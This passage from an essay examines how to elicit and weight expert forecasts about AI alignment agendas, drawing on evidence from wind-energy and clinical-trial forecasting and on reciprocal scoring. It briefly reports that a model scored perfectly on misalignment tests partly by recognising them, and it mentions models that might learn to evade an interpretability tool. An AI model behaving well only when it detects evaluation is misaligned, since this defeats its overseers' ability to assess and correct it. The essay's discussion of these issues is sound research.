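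This makes a strong case against weighting experts' estimates of extinction. It is weaker against forecasts about an agenda's earlier steps, where most probabilities lie between 5% and 95% and a few dozen questions can identify a bad forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor advise preferring policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A government can follow that advice when it decides whether to require incident reports. The advice doesn't help a funder who must choose whether to spend $100 million on interpretability or theory, because refusing to fund an agenda also implies a judgement about its chances, and acting as if they were zero is no easier to justify than an estimate of 20%.

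For the most distant questions, policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities, as Lohn (2026) reminds them in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts to work out which futures to prepare for, and would specify in advance which observations should trigger a change of plan. For example, a funder could decide now to review the whole interpretability grant if the tool's detection rate drops below 80% on any new model.

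### Believers, and research that is hard to check

Weighting experts by their seed scores can't correct the optimism of a panel whose members joined an agenda because they believed in it. It only shifts influence among the members' opinions. If every member puts the agenda's chance of success between 30% and 70%, no set of weights will bring the pooled figure down to 5%.

Sciences usually recover from shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists eventually abandoned the idea because of experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers may not be able to rely on correcting mistakes this way, because the experiment that exposes their mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. For now, they can reliably test their methods only on models less capable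 than people. Bowkis and colleagues mention the Delphi method as one way to improve people's judgement of such research, but doubt that it would be enough.

The same problem can affect the seeds. An expert who predicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect result in tests for misaligned behaviour would have scored well, though the model achieved it partly because it recognised the tests. Several seeds can also share a fault. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new AI system is safe but assume the same theory of how models behave. An expert who accepts that theory might predict all ten results and still be wrong about whether the system is safe.

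Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get worse as AI agents do more of the research. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. An organiser who takes seed questions from such research could reward experts for predicting what reviewers will accept. Replications by a separate team using different methods would be a safer source than unpublished results from a single automated project.

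### Is there a solution to forecast?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) objects to the target question itself. He argues that alignment isn't well defined, that nobody could guarantee it in general even if it were precisely defined, and that achieving it wouldn't prevent much of the harm AI may cause.

On definition, Großmann asks readers to imagine that an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. People at the time would probably have called the system aligned. If Transformers later did great damage, anyone judging by results would have to call the system that invented them misaligned. Großmann therefore wants people to fix the standard before they see the outcome, as a careful elicitation does. His objection rules out the question "Will researchers solve alignment?" but does not apply to "Will this tool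 find at least 95% of planted goals?"

Großmann supports his second claim by citing proofs that no general procedure can certify that every possible AI system behaves well on every possible input. He acknowledges that these results concern the worst case, and that narrow goals can be achieved under restricted conditions. An expert should give almost no chance to an agenda that promises a universal certificate, but could consistently give the interpretability tool a 50% chance. Großmann's point about scale does affect how organisers should write questions. A system that fails once in a million actions will fail about 1,000 times in a billion, so a question about a failure rate should also state how heavily people will use the system.

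The third claim matters most for whether an agenda lowers risk. Großmann describes an experiment in which groups of models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude met business goals better than single models did, but followed the principles less well. He concedes that such studies don't show the individual models were perfectly aligned to begin with. Still, an expert could expect an agenda to reach its technical goal, work on stronger systems, arrive in time and be adopted by every developer, yet reduce risk only slightly. Großmann would spend more on helping institutions withstand the damage. A funder could ask the same panel how much risk $100 million would remove if spent on the agenda and how much if spent on institutions.

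### Energy experts underestimated progress

Energy researchers have checked old elicitations against what happened. In 2015, a team led by Ryan Wiser asked wind power experts to forecast costs for the coming decades. Each expert gave a median estimate and a low estimate, with a 10% chance that the true cost would be lower still. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, compared these forecasts with actual costs. Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 28–36% onshore and 28–49% offshore. Both declines were far larger than even the median expert's low estimate had implied.

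The experts correctly named larger turbines as the most important source of savings, but turbines grew faster than they expected. In the first five years of the 16-year forecast period, turbines achieved 44–48% of the growth expected by 2030. Low interest rates and cheap materials, which Wiser's team had told the experts to ignore, explained only a small part of the forecast error for onshore wind. The spread of competitive auctions probably explained some of the rest. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) reports that virtually all other forecasts from around 2015 were wrong too.

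The experts who forecast best onshore tended to have broad knowledge of the market or technology instead of specialising in one component. Those who did best offshore tended to belong to a group Wiser's team had picked out as leading experts. The type of organisation they worked for made no difference. The better forecasters also gave lower costs and left a wider gap between their low and median estimates. Costs collapsed over the period, which favoured anyone who had forecast low costs, so the wider gap is the more useful clue. It suggests that a test which penalises narrow ranges, as Cooke's does, might have picked out some of the better forecasters.

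Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, extended the comparison to six energy technologies. They compared experts' forecasts with those of four simple models, which assume that costs keep falling at their past rate, either with time or with the amount installed. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. Meng and colleagues caution that six related technologies over at most ten years can't show that models are generally better than experts.

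These forecasters had an easier task than an alignment panel would. People had been building wind turbines for decades, and the costs were public. An alignment panel has no comparable record of how well safety methods keep working as models grow, so it can't fall back on a trend when its experts do badly.

Energy researchers have found a promising way around experts' weakness at predicting costs. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much they had to be customised for each site. They then used data on older technologies to turn these ratings into forecasts of how fast costs would fall. When they checked the method on two kinds of solar power and onshore wind, its forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Alignment researchers could try something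 similar by rating how much a safety method depends on, say, a model writing out its reasoning. They would first need a record of which methods had kept working over several generations of models, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

### Doctors overestimated their own trials

Clinical trials are closer to alignment agendas in that the people running them have a stake in the result. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied with forecasts for their own trial. By the time of the analysis, 104 of these trials had reported a main result, and more had reported on recruitment and timing. The last column of the table shows the score for always forecasting the success rate of similar trials.

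| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Leaders' Brier score | Brier score from past rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant main result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recruited as many patients as planned | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finished on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The leaders' forecasts of the main result were no better than always saying 50%, and their forecasts of recruitment and timing were much worse. But the leaders did know something about the science. If you picked one successful trial and one unsuccessful trial at random, there was a 76% chance that the successful one had received the higher forecast. The figure for finishing on time was 55%, which is close to guessing. A funder who had known about the optimism could have corrected for it and still used the leaders' knowledge. Lowering every forecast of the main result by 16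 percentage points would have cut the Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.22. But that correction comes from hindsight, and an alignment funder has no completed agendas from which to calculate one.

Experts can be too optimistic about other people's research as well. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers forecast whether repeats of laboratory experiments would succeed. None of the five completed repeats did. Among forecasts that leaned either way on whether a repeat would reach statistical significance, only 20% leaned the right way. This shows that the field was too optimistic, but because all five repeats had the same outcome, it is hard to tell which researchers had better judgement.

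Neither the wind survey nor the survey of trial leaders appears to have included seed questions, and each trial leader forecast only one trial, so the surveys can't show whether a good record on other questions would have identified the people to trust. They do suggest how an unweighted alignment panel might go wrong. The wind experts underestimated the progress of a whole industry, as forecasters have repeatedly done with AI, while the trial leaders overestimated their own projects and finished late. If alignment researchers make both mistakes, they will expect dangerous systems later than they actually arrive and their own tools sooner than they are actually ready. Both errors would make them overestimate the chance that a tool is ready in time.

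### Failing a test tells you more than passing it

Skill on seed questions may not carry over to the target question, which is another reason to use seed scores mainly to exclude experts who fail. Suppose half the candidates for a panel are good judges of the distant target, which requires ordinary forecasting skill and an extra skill that the seeds don't test. Suppose also that 80% of the good judges pass the seed test, but so do 60% of the bad ones. Passing then raises the chance that a candidate is a good judge only from 50% to 57%, while failing lowers it to 33%.

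These numbers are invented, and the result depends on good judges usually passing the test. A theorist who understands deception better than anyone might fail because she never follows experiments. The organisers should read her reasons before they discard her estimate, and could ask her to give evidence to the rest of the panel.

Experts' reasons are worth testing, because people can be right by accident. Karger and colleagues propose showing one team's explanations to another team and measuring whether the second team's forecasts improve. If an expert on an alignment panel gave explanations that helped others predict new experiments, that would be stronger evidence than a good score that she understood why methods had worked so far. It still wouldn't prove that her theory holds for much stronger models.

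Intermediate targets can make the questions experts answer more like the unprecedented one. The organisers could ask experts to forecast the tool's detection rate on each new generation of models, and the first signs that models can recognise the tool, without waiting for a model that outperforms human experts. Karger and colleagues recommend choosing early signs that are closely related to the final outcome but not to each other, so that each adds information. They admit that this choice takes judgement and that there is no objective check on whether it was made well. If the expert who says 5% expects the tool to work perfectly until it fails, there may be no early sign to find, which would make her view very hard to test, though it could still be true.

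### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

Some questions, such as how much an agenda reduces risk, can't be settled by waiting for the answer. For such questions, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organisers randomly divide forecasters with good records into two teams and keep the teams apart. Each team predicts the other's median forecast and learns within days how close it came.

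If you expect the other team to look carefully for the truth, and you know nothing about its members' quirks, your best prediction of its answer is your own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking to each other. In the first of their two studies, Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. People scored on each other's forecasts were as accurate as people scored on what happened, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

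The method could be applied to the invented interpretability grant. Each team would estimate the chance of an AI disaster with the tool in use from today and without it, all else being equal. The organisers could then compare how much risk each team thinks the tool removes. Because the question assumes immediate use, the estimates don't depend on whether developers would adopt the tool. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would also pair every slow question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get some feedback straight away even if the answer is decades off.

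But two teams can agree because they share a mistake. Before METR's first trial of AI coding tools, economists and machine learning experts made almost identical forecasts. Both groups expected a speedup, but the trial found a slowdown. If each group had been predicting the other's forecasts, both would have earned nearly perfect scores. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge this danger and think it is worst for questions about the effects of a policy, because no later result can correct the teams.

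Reciprocal scoring can also reward an expert for hiding what she knows. Suppose she has found a flaw in an agenda and thinks its chance of success is 5%, but expects the other team's median to be 40%. If the organisers penalise the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of about 0.12 for reporting 5% and none for reporting 40%. When a field is split into camps, her score also depends on which camp supplies the other team's median.

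An alignment panel should therefore ask each expert for her own forecast and her prediction of the other team's forecast, but pool only the experts' own forecasts. An expert who says 5% but expects the other team to say 40%, for example, may know something they don't, so the facilitator should ask her why she expects the difference before anyone gives a final answer.
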